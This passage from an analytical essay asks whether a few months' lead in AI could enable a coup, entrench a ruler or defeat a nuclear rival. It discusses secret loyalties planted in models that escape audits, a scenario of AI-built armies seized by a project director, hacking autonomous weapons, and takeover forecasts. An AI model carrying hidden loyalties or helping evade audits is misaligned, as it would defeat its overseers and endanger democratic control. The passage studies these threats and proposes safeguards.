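Until then, a better model can help plotters decide whom to approach, forge convincing evidence that other units have joined, and choose the right moment. In Singh's terms, it helps them change what officers expect. It can't make officers obey once they know the evidence is false, and a president who has a phone is hard to silence, as Turkey's plotters found. Davidson told AXRP that American military personnel are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to be too. Even a good forgery would have to overcome both that opposition and that expectation.

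Forethought describes two ways plotters could stage a coup without the army's cooperation. They could have AI design and build new weapons in secret, which would take time because it needs factories, or they could hack the autonomous weapons the army already has. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening, so controlling a fraction of the equipment might be enough. A lead of weeks could be decisive for hacking, because the attack could be quick and the victims would need time to regain control. But hacking works only against an army with enough autonomous weapons to matter, so a short cyber lead becomes more useful to plotters as the army automates.

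### Takeovers that take years

Elected leaders have usually dismantled democracy slowly. Davidson calls this an executive coup and gives Venezuela and Hungary as examples. The leader fills the courts and the legislature with supporters, changes the law to strengthen the president's or prime minister's office, and removes checks one by one. In Venezuela, this took about two decades after Hugo Chávez took office in 1999. Four months is less than 2% of that time, so no short lead could cover the whole process.

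The spread of AI models helps the opposition much more in a gradual takeover than on the night of a coup. An opposition party that gets a good model three months late can still use it to find loopholes in a bill, prepare court cases and plan next year's campaign. Its problem is more likely to be a lack of money and chips, since a government can run its AI adviser for far longer on each question.

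Davidson worries about leaders who can keep similar AI from their opponents. A government might do this through licensing or security rules, which could last as long as it stayed in office. He also expects AI to free leaders from needing a broad coalition. A leader who wants to watch every journalist currently has to find officials willing to do it and justify it to them. With AI systems in those jobs, fewer people could object. Because this advantage comes from replacing staff, it would continue even if the opposition had an identical model.

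### Loyalties planted during a lead

A company with a short lead could use secret loyalties to take over a state slowly. If it were ahead for four months, it might use that time to build a hidden loyalty into a model, then wait for the government to put the model or its descendants into the army. The company would not need to still be ahead at the time of the coup, as long as the loyalty stayed hidden until then.

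Forethought illustrates this with a fictional American project to build superintelligence. Its director replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him and has it plant the same loyalty in every later system. Outside testers miss this because the project is far ahead of them. The army fields drones and robots built on those systems, and the director uses them to surround the White House. The scenario requires the project to stay ahead of every tester from the first loyal model until the robots are in service, which would take years.

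A short lead would leave testers a long time to look for the hidden loyalty. If the company plants it today, other developers reach the company's level in four months, and the army fields the system in three years, testers have 32 months with tools as good as those used to hide it. That is enough time for ten quarterly audits. If each audit has a 10% chance of finding the loyalty, its chance of surviving all ten is 0.9^10, or 35%. That falls to less than 3% if each audit has a 30% chance of finding it.

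Those figures assume that each audit is an independent attempt, but auditors who miss the loyalty because they cannot examine the right material will probably keep missing it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The objective was much cruder than a loyalty designed by superhuman AI would be, so the successes are only mildly reassuring. The failure matters more, because customers who buy access to a model can usually only question it too.

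A lead of a few months could be long enough to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. Whether the loyalty lasts until it is useful depends mainly on what the company lets others inspect, and a company hiding such a loyalty would resist inspection.

### Remedies and what they cover

Forethought matches its remedies to the risks.

| Weakness | Remedy |
|---|---|
| AI workers obey one leader | Train them to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup; let no single person command enough military AI to stage one |
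| A model may have a secret loyalty | Independent audits of the model, its training data and its code; separate teams for each stage of development; several suppliers for the armed forces |
| One project is far ahead of the rest | Avoid merging projects unless another risk requires it; share capabilities with auditors, government safety institutes and legislators from all major parties |
| A few people inside a project have the best model | Require several people to approve the use of models without safeguards; log every use; give staff, the board and auditors the same access as executives |

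Sharing access does the most to shorten a lead over domestic institutions, since it gives them the capability before any rival company has caught up. Forethought would vary access by type of capability. It would make strategic advice public in most cases, because an opposition party needs it as much as a president does. It would give hacking skills first to people who protect critical systems, and keep military research with a few government bodies that watch one another. This reduces the risk of a coup without handing dangerous tools to terrorists, though each additional recipient is another target for theft.

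Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards before seizing power. It hopes that no one person could remove some of them, such as limits written into contracts and enforced by the supplier's software, and that leaders who never see a clear opportunity may never plan a coup. The safeguards have to be in place before AI can help much with a takeover, so a parliament that needs a year to install new software would have to start at least a year before then.

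Buying from several suppliers only partly protects an army from a coup. If three companies each provide a third of its autonomous systems and one company's systems are secretly loyal to its chief executive, that executive controls a third of the machines. Davidson thinks a tenth could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. So the army also has to decide in advance what the other machines should do. Forethought tentatively suggests forbidding autonomous weapons to fire on citizens at home and leaving any human uprising to human soldiers. The rule would still let the weapons fight hostile AI systems inside the country, but they would first have to identify which of the army's own machines had changed sides.

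## Could fast AI progress turn months into a decisive gap?

The example of the hidden loyalty assumed that AI kept improving at about its present speed, which gave outside testers 32 months to search with tools as good as the company's own. If AI systems took over AI research and made it ten times as fast, a company's four-month lead over its testers would equal more than three years of progress at the present pace. Some people therefore think that a lead of a few months, which has decided little so far, could become decisive during such a takeoff.

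### How long the takeoff lasts

Bostrom made the classic version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He expected the leading project to be a few months to a few years ahead, as in the technology races he had studied, and compared that lead with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days, the first project will almost certainly finish it before the second begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it side by side and none is likely to get far ahead. A takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome.

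Nick Bostrom described the speed of a takeoff as the effort and skill that go into improving a system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. People supply the effort at first, but beyond a certain point the AI supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort available for the next.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner expected hundreds of millions of copies of a human-level AI to automate AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. A company or country six months ahead when that began could be five years of progress ahead by the end. Aschenbrenner compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when a large army lost within weeks to one with better sensors, aircraft and guided weapons.

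This argument holds only if the lag stays about as long while everything else speeds up. Followers also speed up, and they can copy the leader. Kokotajlo found a related mistake in his own 2019 post, where he had treated a lead in secret ideas as a lead in time.

### What happens to the lag when everyone speeds up

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the contest in *Agreements Have a Clock*. His follower advances in two ways. It does research of its own, and it learns from the leader, which closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month. With constant speeds,

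follower's pace = b + d × G,

where b is the pace of the follower's own research, G is the gap, and d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes per month.

If the leader advances at pace a, the gap changes by a − b − dG each month. A leader with a small gap pulls away. As the gap grows, the follower has more to copy and moves faster, until the gap settles at

G = (a − b)/d.

From then on both move at the same pace, and the follower is G/a months behind:

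lag = (1 − b/a)/d.

The lag depends on the ratio of the two paces, not on how fast either is. If both paces rise tenfold, the gap grows tenfold and the lag stays the same.

Let one unit be the progress the leader makes in a month at today's pace. Suppose the follower's own research is 40% as fast as the leader's and diffusion closes a tenth of the gap each month.

| Case | Leader's pace (a) | Follower's own pace (b) | Diffusion (d) | Settled gap | Settled lag |
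|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6 units | 6 months |
| Everyone's research is ten times as fast | 10 | 4 | 0.1 | 60 units | 6 months |
| Only the leader's is | 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 96 units | 9.6 months |
| Everyone's is, and diffusion halves | 10 | 4 | 0.05 | 120 units | 12 months |
| Everyone's is, and diffusion is ten times as fast too | 10 | 4 | 1 | 6 units | 0.6 months |

The second row shows Aschenbrenner's case, in which the follower is still six months behind, but what would have been five years of progress now happens in that time. The last row shows the best reply to his argument. If AI speeds up copying as much as it speeds up research, the gap in progress stays the same and the lag falls to under three weeks.

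The value of d mainly determines which row is closest to the truth. AI could raise d, since a follower's AI systems could read every paper, test every rumour about a rival's methods and reproduce the results in days. But d could also fall, because a leader can keep its best model off the market, so followers can't distil it, and needs fewer human staff who might take its secrets to a competitor. Even if only the leader speeds up, the lag can't exceed 1/d, or ten months in this example, unless the leader also slows diffusion.

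With d at 0.1, the gap takes about seven months to move halfway to its settled size, and a takeoff might be over by then. Followers also won't speed up on the same day as the leader. Suppose the leader builds an AI researcher that makes its work ten times as fast, and the follower speeds up only once it has built one as good. The follower has more to copy as the leader pulls ahead, so it gets there after 2.8 months instead of six. By then the leader has gained 28 units, more than two years of progress at today's pace. If the follower can absorb at most one unit a month from the leader, it needs more than four months and ends up over 40 units behind.

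### Who keeps the lead

In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as AI improves and computing power grows. His scenario starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader makes this progress in 18 months, and makes the second half of it in about the last three months.

Solving Gan's equations with his published inputs shows that a follower that starts six months behind is only about a third of the way along when the leader finishes. The leader passed that point about five months earlier, so the lag in time has shrunk slightly, but the gap in progress is about eleven times as large as it was at the start.

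Gan also calculates that a leader stays ahead permanently if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone, because what the follower gains from diffusion shrinks to nothing as it catches up. In his scenario, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full pace at the same capability. The leader could therefore cut the share of its computing power that goes into better models from 50% to about 0.9% and still keep the lead. If it cut that share to 0.5%, the follower would pass it after about 20 months.

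A leader that stopped completely for three years while its rival secretly continued would fall behind for a time but still reach the final milestone first, in month 39.6. Gan points out that the rival's temporary lead matters only if the rival can use it before either side reaches that milestone.

These results rest on assumptions. Gan took the six-month lag from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, along with the time a follower needs to catch up if the leader stops. He then chose a diffusion rate of 10.6% of the gap per month to fit both figures. In his model, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, but nobody has measured that share.

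ChinaTalk's rough estimate is that China's lag of six to seven months would double if Chinese laboratories could not follow closely behind American ones. Besides distilling American models, Chinese companies adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proven and buy the same training material for less. A leader would have to block many such routes to slow its followers much.

### Can AI research feed itself?

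In 2025, Forethought published two studies on how quickly AI progress could accelerate. They consider a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves algorithms and training data so quickly that progress speeds up without additional chips.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reduce the title's question to one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last.

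Progress accelerates by itself only if r is above 1. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before, so twice as many researchers finish it in 89% of the time. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work, so twice as many researchers need 19% longer. Eth and Davidson estimated from the history of human research that r is probably a little above 1, but the data are thin and the plausible range includes values well below 1.

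Even with r above 1, the explosion ends when software reaches its physical limits. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that it would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years' worth.

The tenfold rows in the table therefore describe a possibility that Forethought thought somewhat unlikely. The decade of progress in Aschenbrenner's forecast includes only better algorithms, which by his count had contributed about as much as additional computing power. It is therefore equivalent to roughly five years of total progress, which is between Forethought's two thresholds.

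### What the companies' own research shows

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR. Anthropic invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported their findings on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the increase to AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

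METR did this work inside one company, so the estimate is weak evidence of whether competitors have sped up as much. If they have, then under the simplified model the gap between companies doubles while the lag stays the same. If only Anthropic has sped up, the others' lag behind it should grow too.

Measures of output show larger gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The two figures use different starting points, so they aren't exactly comparable, but eight times the code has clearly not produced eight times the progress. Some of the extra code is probably less valuable, and writing code was never the only thing slowing researchers down.

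AI models also have to choose what to try. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* describes a test of this skill, in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar five to seven days. Two people is a very small comparison group, and the article warns that such results can't show when AI research will be fully automated.

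In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback from AI into AI research was not yet self-sustaining. METR's finding is compatible with that, because a company can double its pace with AI's help while people still do enough of the work that progress would slow again if the models stopped improving.

METR's report nevertheless changed some forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter *AI #194* that Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 and that Christiano sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Christiano's view is notable because he made the best-known argument for gradual progress. But that argument allowed for a few years of rapid change, and he may think they have begun. Mowshowitz agrees that the risk in 2027 is substantial but thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much.

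### Chips as a limit

AI researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a research project spends 30% of its time waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast. The project then takes 30% + 7% = 37% of its former time, so research is 2.7 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, research would be only 3.3 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would also have to reduce the computing power that experiments need, for example by learning as much from small ones as people learn from large ones. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to do this. Forethought's higher estimates also depend on it, because they assume the number of chips stays the same.

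Gan assumes a similar limit in his model, where quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the pace of research. He also assumes that the best AI makes research ten times as productive with the same chips, so his model cannot show whether it will.

If chips are the bottleneck, they also affect who stays ahead. A follower can copy an algorithm, but it has to buy or build its data centres. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that stops. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, even if it copied nothing. A country short of chips therefore depends more on copying, so secrecy hurts it more.

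### Six weeks and a few months

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he rejects stopping AI development but asks for a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment with human values. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph in which Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, reasoning that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely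 more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

Leads between companies may be even shorter than that. In May, the best public models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI scored within half a point of each other on Epoch's index, a gap equal to about 13 days of progress. This is consistent with a lag of under a month, but the error in the scores is too large to prove it.

Even against such a short lead, a six-week delay may be a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. Smaller-scale research has continued during the delay and will make up for part of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project modelled how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive as a result. His model gives a median of only two to three days, though he thinks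 the true figure is slightly higher.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining begins. The article also cites an October post in which Amodei said Anthropic had probably lost much of "a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. If he is right, Anthropic was months ahead for a time in early 2026, a much larger lead than was visible in public models in May.

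The table uses the earlier formula, 2^(L/D), to give the ratio of the task lengths that the leader's and the follower's models can handle. It assumes that task length currently doubles every four months and that the lag stays the same when progress speeds up.

| Lag | Present pace | Three times the pace | Ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 4.8 | about 180 |
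| 6 months | 2.8 | about 23 | about 33,000 |

Nobody knows what a ratio of 33,000 would mean in practice, so the smaller figures are more useful. A company would need a ratio of 4 to match four equal rivals combined. With a three-week lead, it would not reach that ratio even if AI progress ran at ten times its present pace, but with a three-month lead it would pass it at three times the present pace. A country six months ahead would be far past a ratio of 4, although the speed-up would have to last long enough for the gap to open.

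Fast progress therefore makes the difference between a lead of weeks and a lead of months matter much more. It also gives companies a strong reason to hide how far ahead they are, so a company that appears to be three weeks ahead might actually be three months ahead.

### Waiting before a model builds the next one

Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

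The proposed wait is longer than the seven weeks that a typical model spends at the top of Epoch's index. If every company waited that long, a new leader would often lose its place before it could use its best model to pull further ahead. That would weaken the feedback that Bostrom's and Aschenbrenner's arguments depend on.

Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically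 assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of self-improvement from a dangerous level of AI, so the waits would add 84 days in total.

A rule that binds only American companies would help foreign ones catch up. In Gan's scenario, a leader that does its research with older models slows down most near the end of the takeoff, and the follower can catch up. Using older models has much the same effect as a waiting period. Gan considers this dangerous because two racing projects raise the risk of a catastrophe. But it would also reduce the risk of concentrated power, since neither project would be far enough ahead to dominate the other.

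ChinaTalk argues that the United States would lose less ground than people expect if American companies advanced more slowly or released models later, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also thinks the American lead over China is more comfortable than Amodei suggests.

How large a lead a country needs before it can safely slow down is a matter of opinion. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody gave her a clear answer. Her paper *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* concludes that the American answer seems to be "the larger, the better". Anyone who believes that a six-month lead could grow into a five-year lead has an obvious reason to agree.

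Better security would slow followers. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their weights harder to steal. In Gan's model, a follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing, and halving the rate of diffusion raises that to 14.9 months.

A waiting period on using a new model for AI research does not limit the company's other uses of it. During Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, the company is not allowed to use the model on research meant to make later models more capable, but the rule would not stop an executive from using it on the first day to break into a regulator's network.

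## Could a few months' lead beat a rival state?

Russia and China can answer an attack with nuclear weapons. A state trying to use an AI lead to dominate either one would first have to remove the rival's second-strike capability, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. It would have to do so before the rival had comparable AI or an adequate defence.

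Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about this task in *Foreign Affairs* and discussed it in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. They describe three ways to do it: destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down whatever the rival launches. If none of these works, they expect other kinds of superiority to have limited effect. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they have little power to make its government give up anything it cares about.

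### A sudden leap that also defeats retaliation

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States should race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Proponents assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman think this would require a very rapid leap in military capability that undermines the rival's threat of nuclear retaliation. If capability improves gradually, the rival can keep up through its own project or by copying the leader's. It can also see that it is losing while it still has time to attack the leader's project or force the leader to stop.

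Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that one step in capability would be enough, since a leader might have to be many levels ahead of its competitors. They add that such a gap is hard to open if each frontier advance takes more resources than the last, because a follower can distil the leader's models and catch up using fewer resources than the leader needs to move on. Slow progress in robotics would also delay the manufacture of any weapons the leader's AI designed. They consider the question open, since better algorithms could still produce a large lead.

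An AI takeoff could produce the sudden leap by turning a six-month lead into years of progress. Both pairs of authors reply that such speed would leave the least time to make the AI controllable, and a state that lost control of its AI would have no advantage to use. Even a state that kept control would have to deal with its rival's submarines, missile trucks and buried bunkers.

### Disabling the command networks

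A cyberattack on the rival's nuclear command system needs the least construction. The attacker would use AI to find flaws in the networks that detect incoming missiles and pass on launch orders, break in, and disable all the networks at the right moment. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way AI might help against a nuclear command system, though he is very unsure how well the defences would hold. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into AISI's hardest simulated network, but nobody was defending it.

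States probably protect nuclear command networks better than almost any others. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links, and states add backups that run on different software and frequencies. An attacker would have to stay inside the network undetected for some time. It could rehearse only on a model built from what its spies had learned, because the rival might mistake a test on the real system for the start of a nuclear war.

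Even a completely successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to be opened if the commander concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed to retaliate automatically if the national leadership appeared to be gone. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack would be more useful for delaying a response while other forces hunted for the rival's nuclear weapons. A lead of a few months might be long enough for the intrusion, but the attacker would need those other forces to be ready on the same day.

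### Finding submarines and launchers

Russia and China move some of their missiles on large trucks. Satellites already photograph much of the ground these trucks cover, but analysts cannot keep up with the images. AI could search the images much faster, and public pictures from military parades could help train it. This would not require new satellites, so a state could do much of the work within a few months of getting a better model.

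The rival can respond cheaply, however, by hanging netting over roads, building decoys, driving the trucks faster or moving them under cloud. Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI could also help states plan such deceptions, offsetting the searcher's gains. He thinks some of these search problems may be computationally too hard even for very advanced AI. As Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, many of these defences do not require AI as good as the attacker's.

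Submarines are much harder to find. Radar does not work through seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But the attacker would first need a great many sensors, some of them in waters that the rival patrols, and the rival could confuse them by playing recordings of submarines underwater. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

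Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried. He proposes finding submarines with a dense constellation of radar satellites, which would detect their wakes, and with laser satellites, which in clear weather could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028, and Pimpale expects AI to make projects on this scale affordable by the mid-2030s. A state that gained a four-month lead tomorrow would not have these systems in place.

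An attacker must be nearly certain of destroying each target, and must strike them all at the same moment. Suppose the rival has five submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers. If the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine and a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, and the attempts are independent, its chance of destroying them all is 0.95^5 × 0.99^100, or about 28%. To raise that to 95%, it would need a success rate of about 99.95% against every target.

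Real failures would probably come in groups. One good decoy could fool the system many times, and a method that reliably finds one launcher might find them all. The odds could therefore be much better than 28%, but the attacker could not test this beforehand. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons.

### Shooting down what survives

If missile defence were good enough, an attacker could leave a few of its rival's nuclear weapons intact. The defence would have to be very good, though, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. A defence that stopped 95% of them would still let ten through.

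American missile defence plans under discussion would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an attack on the scale Russia could launch. Interceptors have less than 30 minutes to hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. The warheads are surrounded by decoys, which cost far less than the interceptors. AI could help distinguish decoys from warheads, but the rival controls what its decoys look like and can mislead anyone who watches its tests. The rival could also deliver weapons by other means, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

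Pimpale's case for missile defence depends on cost. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses. He expects AI to take over most of the design, testing and paperwork, and gives an example in which the interceptor costs $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, but he forecasts about a tenfold saving for military hardware in general, which would leave the interceptor costing as much as the missile.

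His evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and administration made up between 49% and 69% of their spending, and production the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. To reach a factor of ten, production costs would also have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale thinks they could fall a long way, because suppliers' prices also include expensive design and testing. His example is a satellite navigation sensor that sells for over $100,000 and may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But that saving would depend on automating the suppliers too, which would take much longer than training a better model.

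How good the defence has to be is partly a political judgement. Many academics think that having even a tenth of the rival's arsenal hit one's own cities would be unacceptable, so destroying the other 90% first achieves little. American policy has long placed some value on limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that held this view strongly might attack with a smaller advantage, or at least persuade its rival that it would.

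### Weapons nobody has built yet

Superhuman AI might invent a way around all these obstacles. Nobody knows how long new weapons would take to develop, but the leader would still have to make enough of them, place them near the rival's forces and train people or machines to use them together. One idea is to send tiny drones to jam the mechanisms that launch missiles. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks this is unlikely to succeed completely and could leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

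More accurate versions of existing weapons would also affect the decision whether to attack. Pimpale cites 2017 research on attacking missile silos with smaller nuclear warheads that land within metres of them. He says this could reduce the death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken the moral objection that restrained American leaders during their nuclear monopoly. The attacker would still need to manufacture and deploy the warheads, and to deal with the rival's submarines.

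| Route | Work that has to wait for better AI | Likely time | Could the rival see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling command networks | Finding flaws, getting in, rehearsing on a model | Months or more | Only if it detects the intruder |
| Finding mobile launchers | Searching images already collected | Weeks to months | Probably not |
| Tracking submarines | Satellites, sensors and underwater drones | Years | Yes |
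| Missile defence | Thousands of interceptors | Years to decades | Yes |
| New weapons | Design, factories and deployment | Probably years | Perhaps, once production starts |

The times for command networks, launchers and new weapons are rough judgements. No single route is enough against a rival with submarines, so a state would have to wait for the slowest one it needs. The quick routes are also the ones a rival is least likely to notice. Winter-Levy similarly distinguishes better processing of existing intelligence, which can happen invisibly, from large construction projects, which give other states time to respond. A lead of a few months might therefore let a state secretly locate many of its rival's missile trucks, while the submarines remained out of reach.

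### Sabotage by the follower

A rival that is still behind could sabotage the leader's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival that came close to building superintelligence. They expected a stalemate in which each state held back because it expected the others to wreck its project. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They also recommended making the stalemate more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

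Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, divides the argument for MAIM into three claims, with the United States as leader and China as follower. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happened, he gives another 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as predicted. The estimates are Delaney's personal judgements, but they show that someone can find each step more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

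His list of possible attacks starts with hacking training runs and hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables. It escalates to assassinations of researchers, missile strikes, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the United States. He thinks the milder actions are far more likely. China would probably start with them, which would also let it show how much it was prepared to risk.

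In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi objects that deterrence of this kind works only if every government takes superintelligence seriously and knows that the others do. States have rarely attacked to stop a dangerous weapon, and North Korea bet correctly that nobody would do enough to stop it from getting the bomb. Thezvi also questions what a few months of delay would achieve. In Gan's model, stopping the leader for six months would shorten a six-month lead without ending it. The shorter lead could still matter a great deal if the leader needed all six months for its plan.

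There is also no obvious moment to act, because a company can enlarge its training runs a little at a time, whereas a nuclear launch is a distinct event. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips would keep making AI cheaper to train, so attacks on large data centres could slow progress without stopping it for good.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that MAIM also needs AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. Companies that protect their models well make both copying and covert sabotage harder. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a rival might then be able to threaten only missile strikes, and might launch them because it wrongly believed a data centre was training a dangerous system.

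### Danger without victory

A follower that expects to catch up in a few months has good reason to wait. Delaney counts this as an argument against MAIM, because China will not need to attack if it trusts its ability to copy American progress. The danger of an attack grows if the follower suspects that this lead will be harder to close than earlier ones, perhaps because AI has begun to speed up the leader's research or because better security has cut off access to the leader's ideas. Katzke and Futerman describe the leader's dilemma as a choice between letting a rival keep up by stealing its work and securing that work at the risk that the rival uses force.

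The follower could have reason to sabotage the leader even if it thinks defeat is unlikely. Suppose its government considers being disarmed as bad as nuclear war, and thinks sabotage has a 3% chance of starting one. If sabotage would halve the leader's chance of disarming it, the government gains from sabotage whenever it thinks that chance would otherwise be above 6%. These numbers are invented, and a real government would also count the cost of ordinary retaliation. But they show why a lead almost certainly too short for victory could still provoke an attack. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, players who were behind in the AI race regularly started direct military conflicts. This is weak evidence about governments, because players risk nothing by starting a war in a game.

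The leader is also under pressure to use any advantage it has found, because the advantage will soon disappear. The prospect of nuclear retaliation is a powerful reason not to, but the follower can't be sure that the leader will be deterred. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that experts at RAND workshops had considered this problem. If AI made a country's nuclear weapons easier to target, that country might build more of them or even strike first.

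Ordinary precautions can also cause a disaster. A state that fears for its missile trucks may drive them faster, and one that fears for its command network may let junior officers launch without orders from the capital. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that such measures protect a state's ability to strike back but cause more accidents. Pimpale expects states to react in similar ways long before anyone has completed the satellites and interceptors he describes. If so, the follower could spend the months of the leader's advantage on high alert against an attack the leader never seriously considered.

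Katzke and Futerman nevertheless believe that cooperation is rational. In their example, each state gets 10 if both refrain from racing and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, while the one that held back gets nothing. If p is the probability that the other state will hold back, holding back is the better choice when

10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/9.

A state therefore needs only slight trust in its rival to hold back from racing. This result depends on racing alone having a low value because of the risks of war, losing control of the AI and tyranny at home. Someone who expected a quick and safe victory would value racing alone above 10 and race whatever the rival did. A government that expects its lead to end before it can disarm anyone has little reason to value racing alone so highly.

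### Why one's own state is an easier target

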